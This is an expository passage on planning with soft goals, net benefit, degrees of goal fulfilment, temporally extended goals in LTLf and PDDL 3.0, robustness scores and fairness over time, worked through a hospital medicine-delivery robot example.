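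A net-benefit planner also serves only A, although it has no limit, because going on to B costs another 4 and adds only 3. If the hospital set a limit of 6, an oversubscription planner would serve both wards, while a net-benefit planner would still stop after A. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) describes the difference as one of emphasis. Work on oversubscription assumes that the planner cannot achieve every goal, while work on net benefit allows that it could, but that achieving them all may not be worth the cost.

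Net benefit therefore allows costs to outweigh a goal, which they never can under the classical test. It also requires worth and cost to be in the same unit. If the hospital doubled both worths, to 20 and 6, serving A alone would have a net benefit of 18 and serving both would have 20, so the robot should now go on to B. The doubling would not change which plan oversubscription planning chooses, because it never subtracts a cost from a worth.

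Smith notes that a simple method of choosing goals before planning for them can work well for some satellites that observe the earth. The scheduler goes through the requests in order of importance and accepts each one that still fits. This relies on the resources a goal needs not depending on which goals come before it, but for a rover they do.

In Smith's example, the rover has 8 units of energy, and geologists want a sample and an image from one rock and an image from another. Each rock is 4 units from the start, and the two are 2 units apart. Taking the sample uses 3 units and taking each image uses 1. The rover can take the sample and the image at the first rock for 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 units, or both images for 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8. If each goal were considered separately, the sample would need 7 units and each image 5, so the rover would seem able to achieve only one of the three. In the delivery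 task, too, achieving two goals together takes less than the sum of achieving each alone, since serving A costs 2 and serving B costs 5, but serving both costs 6.

Smith deals with this by first solving a simplified problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol must collect as much prize money as possible from a set of cities. The planner uses the solution as a guide to which goals to pursue and in what order, though the detailed plan may use more or less of the available resources than expected.

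Benton and colleagues also point out that goals chosen before planning may be impossible to achieve together. In their example, a truck carries three packages and four places each need one, so a planner that commits to all four deliveries will fail. Their own planner does not commit in advance. Since every goal is optional, any sequence of actions the truck can carry out counts as a plan, including doing nothing. The planner starts from the empty plan, records each better plan it finds, and can return the best so far when time runs out.

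### Turning soft goals into costs

Soft goals look like an addition to classical planning, but Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, show that a planner doesn't need them if it can handle action costs. They give a mechanical way to translate a net-benefit task into a task with required goals only. The best plan for the new task gives the best plan for the old one. Applied to the delivery task, the translation has five steps:

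1. Add a fact, normal-mode, that is true at the start, and make it a precondition of every original action.
2. Add an action, *end*, that costs 0, makes normal-mode false and makes another new fact, end-mode, true. Nothing can make normal-mode true again, so after *end* the robot can neither move nor hand anything over.
3. Add the facts settled(A) and settled(B), both false at the start, and make these the required goals in place of served(A) and served(B).
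4. Add an action *collect* for each ward. *Collect*(A) costs 0, requires end-mode and served(A), and makes settled(A) true.
5. Add an action *forgo* for each ward. *Forgo*(A) requires end-mode and that ward A has not been served, and it also makes settled(A) true. It costs 10, the worth of serving A, while *forgo*(B) costs 3.

STRIPS preconditions can require only that facts be true, so "ward A has not been served" needs a fact of its own. Keyder and Geffner add one where necessary, but in the delivery task carrying(A) already expresses this. They also add a fact for "not yet settled", which *collect* and *forgo* both require and delete, so the planner uses exactly one of them for each ward.

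A robot that serves only ward A now has the plan: move to A, hand over, *end*, *collect*(A), *forgo*(B). The trip costs 2 and forgoing B costs 3, for a total of 5. The four possibilities compare as follows:

| Served | Trips | Forgone worth | Total cost | Net benefit in the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Neither | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| B only | 5 | 10 | 15 | −2 |

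In every row, the total cost and the net benefit add up to 13, the worth of both wards together. The proof that this always happens is short. The new cost is the old cost plus the worth of the goals that the plan misses. The worth of the missed goals is the worth of all the goals minus the worth of the achieved ones. So

new cost = *c*(π) + (total worth − achieved worth) = total worth − net benefit.

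The total worth is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest new cost has the highest net benefit.

Costs and required goals are therefore enough to express soft goals whose worths add up. A modeller can write an optional condition as a required one that the robot may satisfy by incurring a cost instead of achieving the condition. This makes the third part of the fulfilled-or-not assumption, that every listed condition is required, less restrictive than it looks.

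The original goal was met only if the robot served both wards. After the translation, however, the robot can settle both wards from any state, so any course of action can be extended into a plan, and only the costs distinguish good results from bad ones. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds, as many do, could leave the robot at the store, forgo both wards and report success at a cost of 13.

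Benton and colleagues found that a planner that handles soft goals directly did better than a version that translates them into costs. Keyder and Geffner explain that the translating version had a poor method for estimating costs, which led it to forgo all the soft goals. It also had to consider the *collect* and *forgo* actions in every possible order, which for ten soft goals means 3,628,800 orders with the same result. Keyder and Geffner avoid this by fixing one order in advance.

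Their own experiments favoured the translation. On 180 problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition, the winner of the net-benefit track solved 71, and a cost-minimising planner solved 78 of the translated versions. They also compared planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best. The cost-based planner LAMA found the best plan, alone or tied, for 97 of 110 problems according to their table (98 according to their text), while the best planner that handled soft goals directly did so for 34. Part of the difference is due to the planners rather than the translation. The one that solved 78 belongs to a family whose net-benefit version used a different search algorithm and a crude method that roughly amounted to finding an optimal plan for each subset of the goals. The other two planners tested in both versions gained little from the translation.

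The translation does not make the problem easy either. Classical and net-benefit planning are both PSPACE-complete, but a finer analysis separates them. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* (Aghighi and Bäckström, 2015) shows that with positive whole-number costs, finding a lowest-cost plan is no harder than finding a shortest one. If some actions have zero cost, it becomes much harder by the paper's measure. One way to see why is that a cost limit of 10 allows at most ten actions if each costs at least 1, but any number of zero-cost actions. Net-benefit planning falls into the harder group even if every action has a positive cost. This fits with Keyder and Geffner's result, because their translation always adds the zero-cost actions *end* and *collect*.

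### When worths do not add up

Adding up the worths assumes that serving B is worth the same whether or not the robot serves A. For the hospital whose new drug is dangerous in combination with the old one, serving both wards is best, serving neither is second best, and serving only one is worst. Addition cannot produce this order, because serving neither would be better than serving A alone or B alone only if both worths were negative, and then serving both would be worst.

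Keyder and Geffner extend their method to formulas, which solves this case. The hospital can put a worth of 10 on "both wards or neither ward" and a further 8 on "both wards". Serving both is then worth 18, serving neither 10, and serving only one 0. After subtracting the costs of the trips, the totals are 12 for both, 10 for neither, −2 for only A and −5 for only B. To translate "both or neither", the modeller adds a new fact and treats it as an ordinary soft goal worth 10. Two free actions can make the fact true, one available if both wards have their medicine and the other if neither does. Penalties, which some planners use for broken norms, can be handled the same way, because a penalty for a condition is equivalent to a reward for its absence.

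The hard part is now choosing the numbers. With *n* wards there are 2ⁿ combinations, and in the worst case each could need its own worth. Wellman and Doyle wanted to spare the modeller this work, and soft goals do so only as long as most worths can be added together.

### Explaining conflicts and cutting plans

Users who can't put a number on each goal may still be able to choose once they know which goals conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built around this idea. It looks for minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that can't all be achieved together, though the remaining ones can if the user drops any one of them. It also looks for minimal correction sets, which are sets of goals that the user can drop to make the rest achievable, but only by dropping all of them.

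Their example is a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both need the evening, so these two goals form a minimal unsolvable subset, and the parent can resolve the conflict by giving up either. In the delivery task with a cost limit of 5, the goals for the two wards conflict in the same way.

Suppose there is also a ward C, and the robot has time for A and C together or for B alone. The minimal unsolvable subsets are {A, B} and {B, C}. A correction set has to remove at least one ward from each of these subsets, so there are two minimal ones, {B} and {A, C}. The second is larger but still minimal, because dropping only A leaves B and C in conflict, and dropping only C leaves A and B in conflict. The hospital can see from these sets what it would have to give up, and can then decide whether ward B matters more than the other two.

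Fouilhé and colleagues' system uses large language models to translate the user's questions into formal ones and the formal answers back into ordinary language, while conventional algorithms do the planning. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time for dinner, the system answers that the match would have to be dropped. In a pilot study, people without training often had trouble thinking of questions, so the system also suggests some. The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a user may not be able to read through them all.

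Sometimes the budget shrinks after the user already has a plan. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) studies how to remove actions from a plan, keeping the others in their original order, so that the rest still works, stays within a cost limit and is worth as much as possible. One example is space operations, where operators may prefer skipping parts of a verified command sequence to sending a new, unverified one.

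Cutting an approved plan can achieve much less than starting again. Suppose the hospital has approved a plan that serves B and then A, at a cost of 9, and the limit drops to 5. The robot can keep the trip to B and the handover there, which is worth 3. It cannot serve A, because the plan contains no direct trip from the store to A and the route through B costs 9. A planner that could start again would serve A at a cost of 2, for a worth of 10. If the approved plan had served A first, cutting it would give the same result as starting again.

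Choosing which actions to cut from a plan is NP-complete, even when their order is fixed. Del Toro and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers 3, 5 and 6 become the costs of three independent actions, each achieving a goal worth as much as the action costs. If the target is 8, the problem is to decide whether a reduced plan can cost at most 8 and be worth at least 8. Because cost and worth are equal for every action, such a plan must total exactly 8, which is possible here by keeping the actions that cost 3 and 5. In their experiments, integer programming, a standard method for optimising whole-number choices under linear constraints, solved plan-reduction problems better than oversubscription planning did.

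The difficulty of planning with soft goals can depend as much on the goal values and action costs as on the planning itself. *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* reports that finding the best plan in oversubscription planning remains hard even under the strictest restrictions on task structure the paper considers, while some easy cases of classical planning stay easy with net benefit. But *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025), which assumes moderate cost limits, reports that when all goals have the same value and all actions have the same cost, oversubscription planning moves to a different complexity class, while net-benefit planning does not.

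### One goal met to a degree

A soft goal still gives no credit for partial fulfilment. If the goal is to serve ward A by noon, the robot gets none of the goal's worth if it delivers the medicine at ten past twelve.

To see how common this treatment of goals was, Haddawy and Hanks surveyed the proceedings of three planning conferences, held in 1992, 1994 and 1996. They found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify. In 55 of them, a plan's success depended only on whether it met the goal at the end.

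They also worked out which preferences this definition fits when actions can have uncertain results. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A planner that always picks the plan most likely to meet the goal will always maximize expected utility only if utility has just two levels, a high one for every outcome in which the goal holds at the end and a low one for every other outcome.

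A ward that has some use for late medicine doesn't have such a utility function. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of delivering the medicine by noon and otherwise delivers nothing. Another has an 80 per cent chance of delivering it by noon and otherwise delivers it ten minutes late. If delivery by noon has a utility of 1, delivery ten minutes late 5/6 and no delivery 0, the plans' expected utilities are 0.9 and about 0.97, so the second plan is better even though it is less likely to meet the deadline.

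In Haddawy and Hanks's model, each goal *i* has its own utility function *U*ᵢ, which can take values between "not met at all" and "fully met". Another function, *U*ᵣ, covers resources such as fuel and money. In the simplest version, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum,

*U* = *k*₁*U*₁ + … + *k*ₙ*U*ₙ + *k*ᵣ*U*ᵣ.

The weights determine how much of one goal the user would give up for more of another. An outcome is again a whole history, so its value can depend on when the robot serves a ward as well as whether it does.

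The sum requires the goals to be independent, meaning that the value of meeting one to a certain degree doesn't depend on how far the others are met. Conditions that depend on each other have to go into a single goal. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of having a truck both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., where either one without the other is presumably of little use. By this rule, the hospital with the dangerous mixture of drugs has one goal, "both wards served", while an ordinary hospital has two. So whether serving only ward A meets one of two goals or fails to meet the only goal depends on the hospital's preferences as well as on how someone wrote the list.

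When a goal has no natural quantity to measure its fulfilment, the user ranks a few descriptions of possible outcomes. In one example, someone wants block B on top of a red block. The degree of fulfilment is 0 if B is not on anything, 0.7 if it is on something that isn't red, and 1 if it is on something red.

A finite list like this can also be written with soft goals. If "B is on something" is worth 0.7 and "B is on something red" is worth a further 0.3, the totals are 0, 0.7 and 1 as before. Keyder and Geffner's method then turns these soft goals into costs. So required goals and costs are enough to express a few fixed degrees judged in the final state. The translation loses the information that both formulas concern the same goal, which a person reading the task might want to know.

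### Deadlines that can slip

Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, had already built a planner, PYRRHUS, for a restricted version of the model. Each of its goals has a condition to achieve, a weight, and a function of time that stays at 1 until the deadline and can only fall afterwards. The planner adds up the weighted results and takes account of the resources the plan uses.

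In the delivery task, suppose the robot leaves the store at 11:20 and each unit of cost takes ten minutes. Both wards want their medicine by noon, and its value falls steadily from 1 at noon to 0 at one o'clock. The weights are 10 and 3 as before.

| Sequence | Ward A | Ward B | Weighted sum | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 11:40, degree 1 | not served | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| A, then B | 11:40, degree 1 | 12:20, degree 2/3 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 | 6 |
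| B only | not served | 12:10, degree 5/6 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| B, then A | 12:50, degree 1/6 | 12:10, degree 5/6 | 1.7 + 2.5 = 4.2 | 9 | −4.8 |

If the goal were that both wards have their medicine by noon, all four sequences would fail. With two yes-or-no soft goals, serving B at 12:20 would be worth nothing, the same as never serving it. With degrees of fulfilment, it is worth 2, but the robot should still stop after A because the extra trip subtracts 4.

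A planner for such goals has to find the best plan, so it can't stop at the first one that passes a test. PYRRHUS avoids some of the extra search by calculating the highest utility that an unfinished plan could still reach. Suppose it has already found the plan that serves only A, with a utility of 8, and is considering plans that begin with the trip to B. The trip reduces utility by 5, and since the robot arrives at 12:10, ward B can contribute at most 2.5. Even if the robot could then serve A on time with no further loss of utility, the total would be 10 + 2.5 − 5 = 7.5. This is below 8, so the planner can drop every plan that begins this way without working out the rest.

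Williamson and Hanks compared PYRRHUS with classical planning in a simulated transport domain. With some utility functions, finding the best plan was much easier than finding any plan that met the goal, and with others it was harder. They described the results as initial and had not yet worked out which utility functions make planning easier. The results still weaken the computational case for yes-or-no tests. A planner needs information that lets it rule out plans, and this can come from a utility function with the right structure as well as from a goal condition.

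### Where the degrees come from

The robot's deadline function was easy to write because it was invented. To find out a real user's preferences, Haddawy and Hanks ask about gambles. In their example, a warehouse wants four tons of tomatoes. The interviewer asks what guaranteed amount would be as good as an even chance of four tons or none. If the answer is two tons, two tons have half the utility of four. The interviewer then asks the same question about an even chance of two tons or none, and so on until there are enough points to draw a curve.

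A user who answered "one ton" to the opening question would assign half the utility to the first ton. The degree of fulfilment after one ton would then be a half, although only a quarter of the tomatoes had arrived. These degrees measure how much the user values what has happened so far, which can be quite different from the share of the work done.

Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2012), in *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents*, start from the progress of the work instead. They write for people who program agents, systems that hold goals over time and revise them as the situation changes. In their account, a goal needs:

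- a progress scale, which is a set of values *D* with an ordering;
- a completion value, *d*ₘᵢₙ, the lowest value on the scale at which the goal counts as fully met;
- an appraisal function, φ, that takes a state of the world and returns the value on the scale that the agent has reached there.

The goal is fully met in a state *s* if φ(*s*) ≥ *d*ₘᵢₙ. Suppose ward A has ordered 20 doses and 15 have arrived. The scale is the number of doses, the completion value *d*ₘᵢₙ is 20 and the appraisal function φ returns 15, so the goal is not fully met. A classical goal also fits the definition, because it has a scale with only two values, false and true, and its completion value is true.

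They also include a function for the highest value the agent could still reach with its present means. If the robot has only 18 doses on board and no way to get more, the function returns 18. The robot then knows in advance that it will not complete the order and can ask the ward whether 18 would do. A result of 20 or more would not guarantee success, because the function gives only an upper limit and may be an estimate.

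Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith illustrate this with a team that has to make an area safe after a chemical leak. The team is too small to do everything, so its commander proposes setting up only two of the three roadblocks. Headquarters insists on the third, because people could otherwise come back into the area, and sends another team to set it up. To have this discussion, the agents need to know which parts of the goal they can achieve and how much each part matters, not just how many roadblocks are complete.

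The same team has to search a forest before dark. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith mention several possible scales, including the time spent searching, which is complete at two hours, and the number of tracks searched, which is complete at three. If one track is left after two hours, the goal is complete on the time scale but not on the track scale. The team cares about whether anyone is still in the forest, and neither scale measures that directly. If somebody chose a poor scale, the agent can reason correctly about its progress and still be wrong about how safe people are.

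### Whether "partly" requires "completely"

One reason Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith give for including a completion value is that "we cannot define partiality without knowing what complete satisfaction means." This seems right for the word "partly". When 15 doses arrive, the order is partly filled if the ward wanted 20 and completely filled if it wanted 15, so we can't tell which by counting the doses.

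But an agent can make many useful comparisons without a completion value. To know that it is further along at 15 doses than at 10, it needs only the scale and the appraisal function. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith's own template for a type of goal includes both of these but not the completion value, which is part of the particular goal.

To weigh one goal against another, an agent needs more than an ordering of outcomes, because it has to know how much better 15 doses are than 10. Haddawy and Hanks show that this doesn't require a point at which the goal is complete. Two reference values can fix a numerical scale, as long as the user prefers one to the other. In the tomato example, where deliveries count for forty minutes, they assign 0 to no deliveries and 1 to a steady tenth of a ton every minute. An outcome can score above 1, which is only a reference point. Earlier deliveries are worth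 more, so delivering all four tons in the first minute would score about 1.95 by their formula.

That warehouse does have a completion value, since tomatoes beyond four tons are useless to it. For another of their warehouses, the goal is to receive as many tomatoes as possible, and it can receive up to ten tons an hour. It seems natural to say that this goal has no point of completion and that ten tons an hour is the most anyone can deliver at present. If ten tons an hour counted as complete fulfilment, a second lorry would raise the standard for complete fulfilment even though the goal had not changed.

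A completion value is also not enough to express progress as a fraction. Suppose ward A started with 10 doses in the cupboard, needs 20, and now has 15. The cupboard holds three quarters of the doses it needs, but the robot has done half its job. To calculate the robot's progress, we also need a starting value, which the definition does not require, and distances on the scale, which an ordering alone does not provide.

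The claim is true of "partly met" but not of "met to a greater degree". A completion value is still useful because an agent can use it to determine when it may stop. If the ward wants as many doses as possible, or if an aim has no completion point at all, the agent needs another way to decide when to stop. In net-benefit planning, it can use cost, so the robot stops when another trip would cost more than the extra doses are worth.

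## Goals about the whole course of a plan

A hospital may care about what the robot does on the way as well as what it has achieved at the end. Suppose the hospital wants the robot never to enter an isolation room between wards A and B. Moving from A into the room costs 1, and so does moving from the room to B, so going through the room costs 2 instead of the usual 4.

The robot can serve A, take the usual route and serve B, for a total of 6. Or it can serve A, cut through the isolation room and serve B, for a total of 4. Either way, the final state is {at(B), served(A), served(B)}, so any condition on the final state holds for both plans or for neither. Adding "the robot is not in the isolation room" to the goal doesn't rule out the second plan, because the robot ends at B in both. A planner that minimises the total will choose the route through the room.

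The modeller can use a goal about the whole trajectory to require that the robot stay out of the room. Deleting the moves into the room from the set of actions would also keep it out, but the model would then be wrong about what the robot can do.

### Kinds of goal by time

The textbook section *Initial States and Goals*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, sorts goals by the states they apply to. An achievement goal must be true in the final state, like every goal in classical planning. A maintenance goal must be true in every state the agent passes through, and often concerns safety, such as staying out of an isolation room. A transient goal must be true in at least one state along the way. For example, a robot might have to stop at a washing station, wherever it ends up. The textbook also lists resource goals, such as using as little fuel as possible, but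 these rank plans and have no threshold for being met.

*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 1998) calls conditions on the whole trajectory "temporally extended goals". Planners write these goals in a temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to different points in time.

### A logic for finite trajectories

The version that suits plans best is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, where a trace is a trajectory with a last state. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build its formulas from facts, "not", "and", and two operators about time:

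- ○φ ("next φ") is true at a state if there is a next state and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at a state if ψ is true there or at some later state, and φ is true at every state before that one, starting from the present.

Other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for "true U φ". "Always φ", written □φ, is short for ¬◇¬φ. *Last* is short for ¬○true, so it is true only in the final state, which has no next state. A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first state.

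| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Both wards have their medicine at the end | ◇(*Last* ∧ served(A) ∧ served(B)) |
| The robot never enters the isolation room | □¬at(room) |
| The robot stops at the washing station at some point | ◇at(wash) |
| Ward B gets nothing until ward A has its medicine | ¬served(B) U served(A) |
| After being in the isolation room, the robot washes | □(at(room) → ◇at(wash)) |

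Some formulas require less on a finite trajectory than they seem to. The formula □◇at(store), "always eventually at the store", only requires the robot to finish at the store, not to keep coming back, so it is an ordinary achievement goal. At the last state, "eventually at the store" can only be true if the robot is already there. And if the robot ends at the store, then from every earlier state it eventually gets there. De Giacomo and Vardi show that "eventually always" reduces to the same requirement. The washing rule in the table keeps its meaning because an "if" separates its two operators.

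LTLf also cannot express some properties of trajectories, such as having an even number of states. De Giacomo and Vardi extend it with regular expressions, which describe patterns of repetition, and the extended logic can express this property. In both logics, deciding whether some trajectory satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning.

Part of the proof translates an entire planning task into one formula. For the robot's move from A to B, one part of the formula requires that if the robot makes this move next, it is at A now. Other parts cover the effects, the facts that stay the same, the initial state and the goal. A plan exists if and only if some trajectory satisfies the whole formula. However, the formula cannot express that the robot is able to move to B whenever it is at A, because a formula of this kind describes only what happens on one trajectory, not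 what the robot could have done instead.

### Turning the formula back into a final-state goal

A planner can handle these formulas by keeping track of the relevant part of the past with a finite automaton. This is a machine that reads a sequence one item at a time, changes state as it reads, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to its final state. For □¬at(room), the automaton needs only two states, *kept* and *broken*. It starts in *kept* and moves permanently to *broken* if it reads a state that contains at(room). It accepts if it ends in *kept*.

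To add this to the delivery task, the modeller introduces a fact called kept that is true at the start. Every move into the isolation room deletes it, and no action adds it. The new goal condition is {served(A), served(B), kept}. The two routes now lead to different final states:

| Route | Cost | Final state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the room | 6 | at(B), served(A), served(B), kept | plan |
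| Through the room | 4 | at(B), served(A), served(B) | failure |

The planner can again judge a course of action by its last state, because that state now records what happened earlier. But the planner has more states to search. With the isolation room on the map, the robot could reach 16 states, four positions for each combination of served wards. With the extra fact it can reach 28, because it can be in any of the 16 after breaking the rule and in 12 of them without having broken it.

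For the washing rule, the modeller adds a fact called clear, which is true at the start. Moving into the isolation room deletes it and washing adds it again, so a robot that has been in the room can still fulfil the goal. With ten separate rules of this kind, the automaton would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to track which rules still required something to happen. Ten extra facts are enough to record this, but the planner may have to search through all the combinations.

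In the worst case, the automaton grows much faster. De Giacomo and Vardi first translate a formula into an alternating automaton, which can follow several branches at once and require all of them to succeed. Its number of states is proportional to the length of the formula. An equivalent nondeterministic automaton, which has a choice of next states and accepts if some series of choices leads to acceptance, can be exponentially larger. A deterministic automaton, which has no choices, can be exponentially larger again. If the alternating automaton has five states, the nondeterministic one can have on the order of 2⁵ = 32 states and the deterministic one 2³², or about four billion. A planner can often avoid building the whole nondeterministic automaton by constructing it piece by piece during the search.

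This is harder when the robot doesn't control everything. If other people open and close doors, the robot needs a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever they do. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, solve this problem as a game on the deterministic automaton and show that it is 2EXPTIME-complete. The time a program needs can therefore grow as an exponential of an exponential. Rules about the past can be easier. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* examines formulas that look back from the end of the trajectory, such as "the robot has never been in the isolation room", and finds that building the deterministic automaton takes exponentially less computation than for formulas that look forwards.

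In *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, Baier and McIlraith (2006) used nondeterministic automata to translate temporally extended goals into classical planning tasks, so that they could use the fast search methods developed for classical planning. On standard test problems, their approach consistently outperformed TLPlan, an earlier planner for such goals, often by orders of magnitude.

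Extra facts about the past can also misdirect a planner's search. To speed up the search for plans that achieve ordinary goals, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Goal Commitment in Planning*, let a planner mark a goal as committed when it achieves it, after which no action may undo the goal. Of 1,816 problems, a leading planner solved 1,593 in their original form and 1,521 with the extra facts. But the extra facts tended to produce lower-cost plans in more of the 64 groups of problems than the original form did. In a block-stacking domain, they reduced plan cost by a factor of up to five, while in another domain the planner went from solving all 20 problems to solving none. The extra facts helped most when the planner had to give up few of its commitments.

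### Constraints and preferences in PDDL

Version 3.0 of PDDL lets users write conditions on the trajectory directly. Its operators include *always*, *sometime*, *sometime-after* (whenever one condition holds, another must hold then or later) and *at-most-once* (a condition may hold during only one unbroken stretch). A condition of this kind can be a constraint, which every plan must satisfy, or a preference, which a plan may violate at a price:

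```
(:constraints
  (preference avoid-room (always (not (at room)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-cost) (* 3 (is-violated avoid-room))))
```

Here `is-violated` is 1 if the robot ever enters the room and 0 otherwise. The route through the room now totals 4 + 3 = 7, so the planner should take the route around it, which totals 6. If the weight were 1 instead of 3, the route through the room would total 5 and the planner should take it. Without the word "preference" and the name that follows it, the condition would be a constraint, and a plan that entered the room would be invalid however low its total.

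The preference is a soft goal about the trajectory. If the modeller adds the fact kept from above, the preference becomes an ordinary soft goal with a worth of 3, and the planner adds up worths and costs as before. It is still either met or not, so a robot that crosses the isolation room once incurs the same penalty as one that spends the afternoon there or returns several times.

Likewise, each trajectory either satisfies a given LTLf formula or doesn't. Goals written in temporal logic can depend on the whole trajectory instead of only the final state, but they are still either fulfilled or not.

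### How far a rule is from being broken

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replace "true" and "false" with a number. They were interested in testing physical systems, where two behaviours can both satisfy a requirement, but one only barely. In their example, whenever a signal falls below −10, it must rise above 10 within two units of time. Two signals satisfy this, but a little noise would make one of them fail.

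Suppose the robot must always stay at least 1 metre away from patients. At each moment, the score of "at least 1 metre away" is the distance to the boundary of the permitted range, with a minus sign if the robot is outside that range. At 1.5 metres the score is 0.5, and at 0.7 metres it is −0.3. The scores of longer formulas follow from these:

- The score of "not φ" is minus the score of φ.
- The score of "φ and ψ" is the lower of the two scores, and the score of "φ or ψ" is the higher.
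- The score of "always φ" is the lowest score φ has at any time, and the score of "eventually φ" is the highest.

If the robot's distances during a trip are 3, 1.5, 0.7 and 2 metres, the scores are 2, 0.5, −0.3 and 1. The rule applies at all times, so the trip's score is the lowest of these, −0.3.

A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it doesn't. A score of 0 can mean either, because a robot whose closest approach is exactly 1 metre scores 0 under both "at least 1 metre" and "more than 1 metre" but satisfies only the first. The size of the score also gives a margin for error. If the robot's closest approach is 1.4 metres, the trip scores 0.4, and any other trip whose distance at every moment differs from this one's by less than 0.4 metres also satisfies the rule.

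The score can underestimate how safe a trajectory is. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal stays at 0, and the rule is that it must always be either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule. But the score is only 1, because the nearest boundary of each range is 1 away from the signal.

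The score measures how large a change in the signal would be needed to alter the verdict, not how bad a violation is. Because "always" takes the lowest value, an hour at 0.7 metres scores −0.3, the same as one second at that distance. Coming that close to five patients also scores the same as coming that close to one. Fainekos and Pappas consider only changes in the signal's value, not its timing, so the score does not measure how late something happened. A user would need something like the deadline functions described earlier to measure lateness. If another rule concerns noise, the combined score compares metres with decibels, so somebody has to decide how many decibels are as serious as 0.3 metres.

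*A Science of CPS Robustness*, on systems that combine computers with physical processes, describes another way to grade a formula, using a logic with one value for "true" and four for different degrees of "false". In ordinary logic, the requirement "if the corridor stays clear, the robot is on time" is true however late the robot is, provided a bag was left in the corridor for even a moment. The five values are meant to ensure that a small departure from the assumption leads to at most a small departure from the promised result.

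### Fairness along the way

Fairness often depends on the order of events. Suppose the robot can make only one delivery a day, to ward A or ward B, for ten days. It could alternate between the wards, or serve A for the first five days and B for the last five. Either way, each ward gets five deliveries. But if the robot alternates, neither ward is ever more than one delivery ahead, whereas under the other schedule A is five ahead after day five.

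Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Remembering to Be Fair*. Two countries each receive 40,000 doses of a vaccine over four months. Either each country gets 10,000 a month, or country A gets 20,000 a month for the first two months and country B gets the same for the next two. The totals are equal, but early access can prevent illness, so sending A all its doses first may seem less fair.

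Their definitions have separate components for the different choices involved. A status function takes the history up to some moment and returns a number for each person or group affected, such as how many deliveries each ward has had. An aggregation function turns a series of these results into a single fairness score, with higher scores being fairer. A filter determines at which moments to assess fairness. This produces several notions of fairness over time:

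- Long-term fairness counts only the end of the history.
- Periodic fairness counts regular moments, such as the end of each week.
- Anytime fairness counts every step.
- Bounded fairness counts the moments that meet some condition, such as each time the server has handed out another dozen doughnuts.

For the two wards, let the gap be the difference between their numbers of deliveries. A smaller gap is fairer, so the score can be minus the gap. The gaps themselves are:

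| Measure | Alternating | A for five days, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of gaps on days 5 and 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum of gaps on every second day | 0 | 12 |
| Sum of gaps on every day | 5 | 25 |
| Largest gap on any day | 1 | 5 |

The gap at the end does not distinguish the schedules. The other measures all favour alternating, but it is perfectly fair by only some of them. The wards are level on every second day, so a hospital that checks only on those days finds nothing wrong.

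These measures all calculate a gap for each moment and then combine the gaps, so they don't record which ward was ahead. Suppose the robot serves A for five days, B for ten and A for five. Ward A is ahead for most of the first ten days and ward B for most of the last ten, by the same amounts. Alamdari and colleagues also define a person's overall unfairness, which compares that person's status with the average at each step and adds up the differences. This comes to 0 for both wards because the advantages and disadvantages cancel out, even though the gap reached 5 in each direction. A patient in ward B who died in the first week would not benefit from the ward's later advantage. Whether being ahead later makes up for being behind earlier is a moral question, and the definitions allow either answer.

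### Learning to be fair

Fairness over time creates the same difficulty as the isolation room, since the present state doesn't show what happened before. Alamdari and colleagues also deal with it by adding a memory to the state. They prove that a finite memory is enough if and only if the status function takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can compute the value for each history. A count that can grow without limit doesn't meet this condition, but an automaton with four states can check the rule "no ward may ever be more than one delivery ahead". It only has to track whether the wards are level, ward A is ahead by one, ward B is ahead by one, or the robot has broken the rule.

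Alamdari and colleagues tested different kinds of memory with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one simulation, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and has five customers. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8. The program picks a customer, and the doughnut is wasted if that customer is absent. The reward is based on Nash welfare, which multiplies people's shares together and so favours equality. With 1 added to each share, giving two people two doughnuts each produces 3 × 3 = 9, while giving one of them all four produces 5 × 1 = 5. The reward uses the logarithm of this product.

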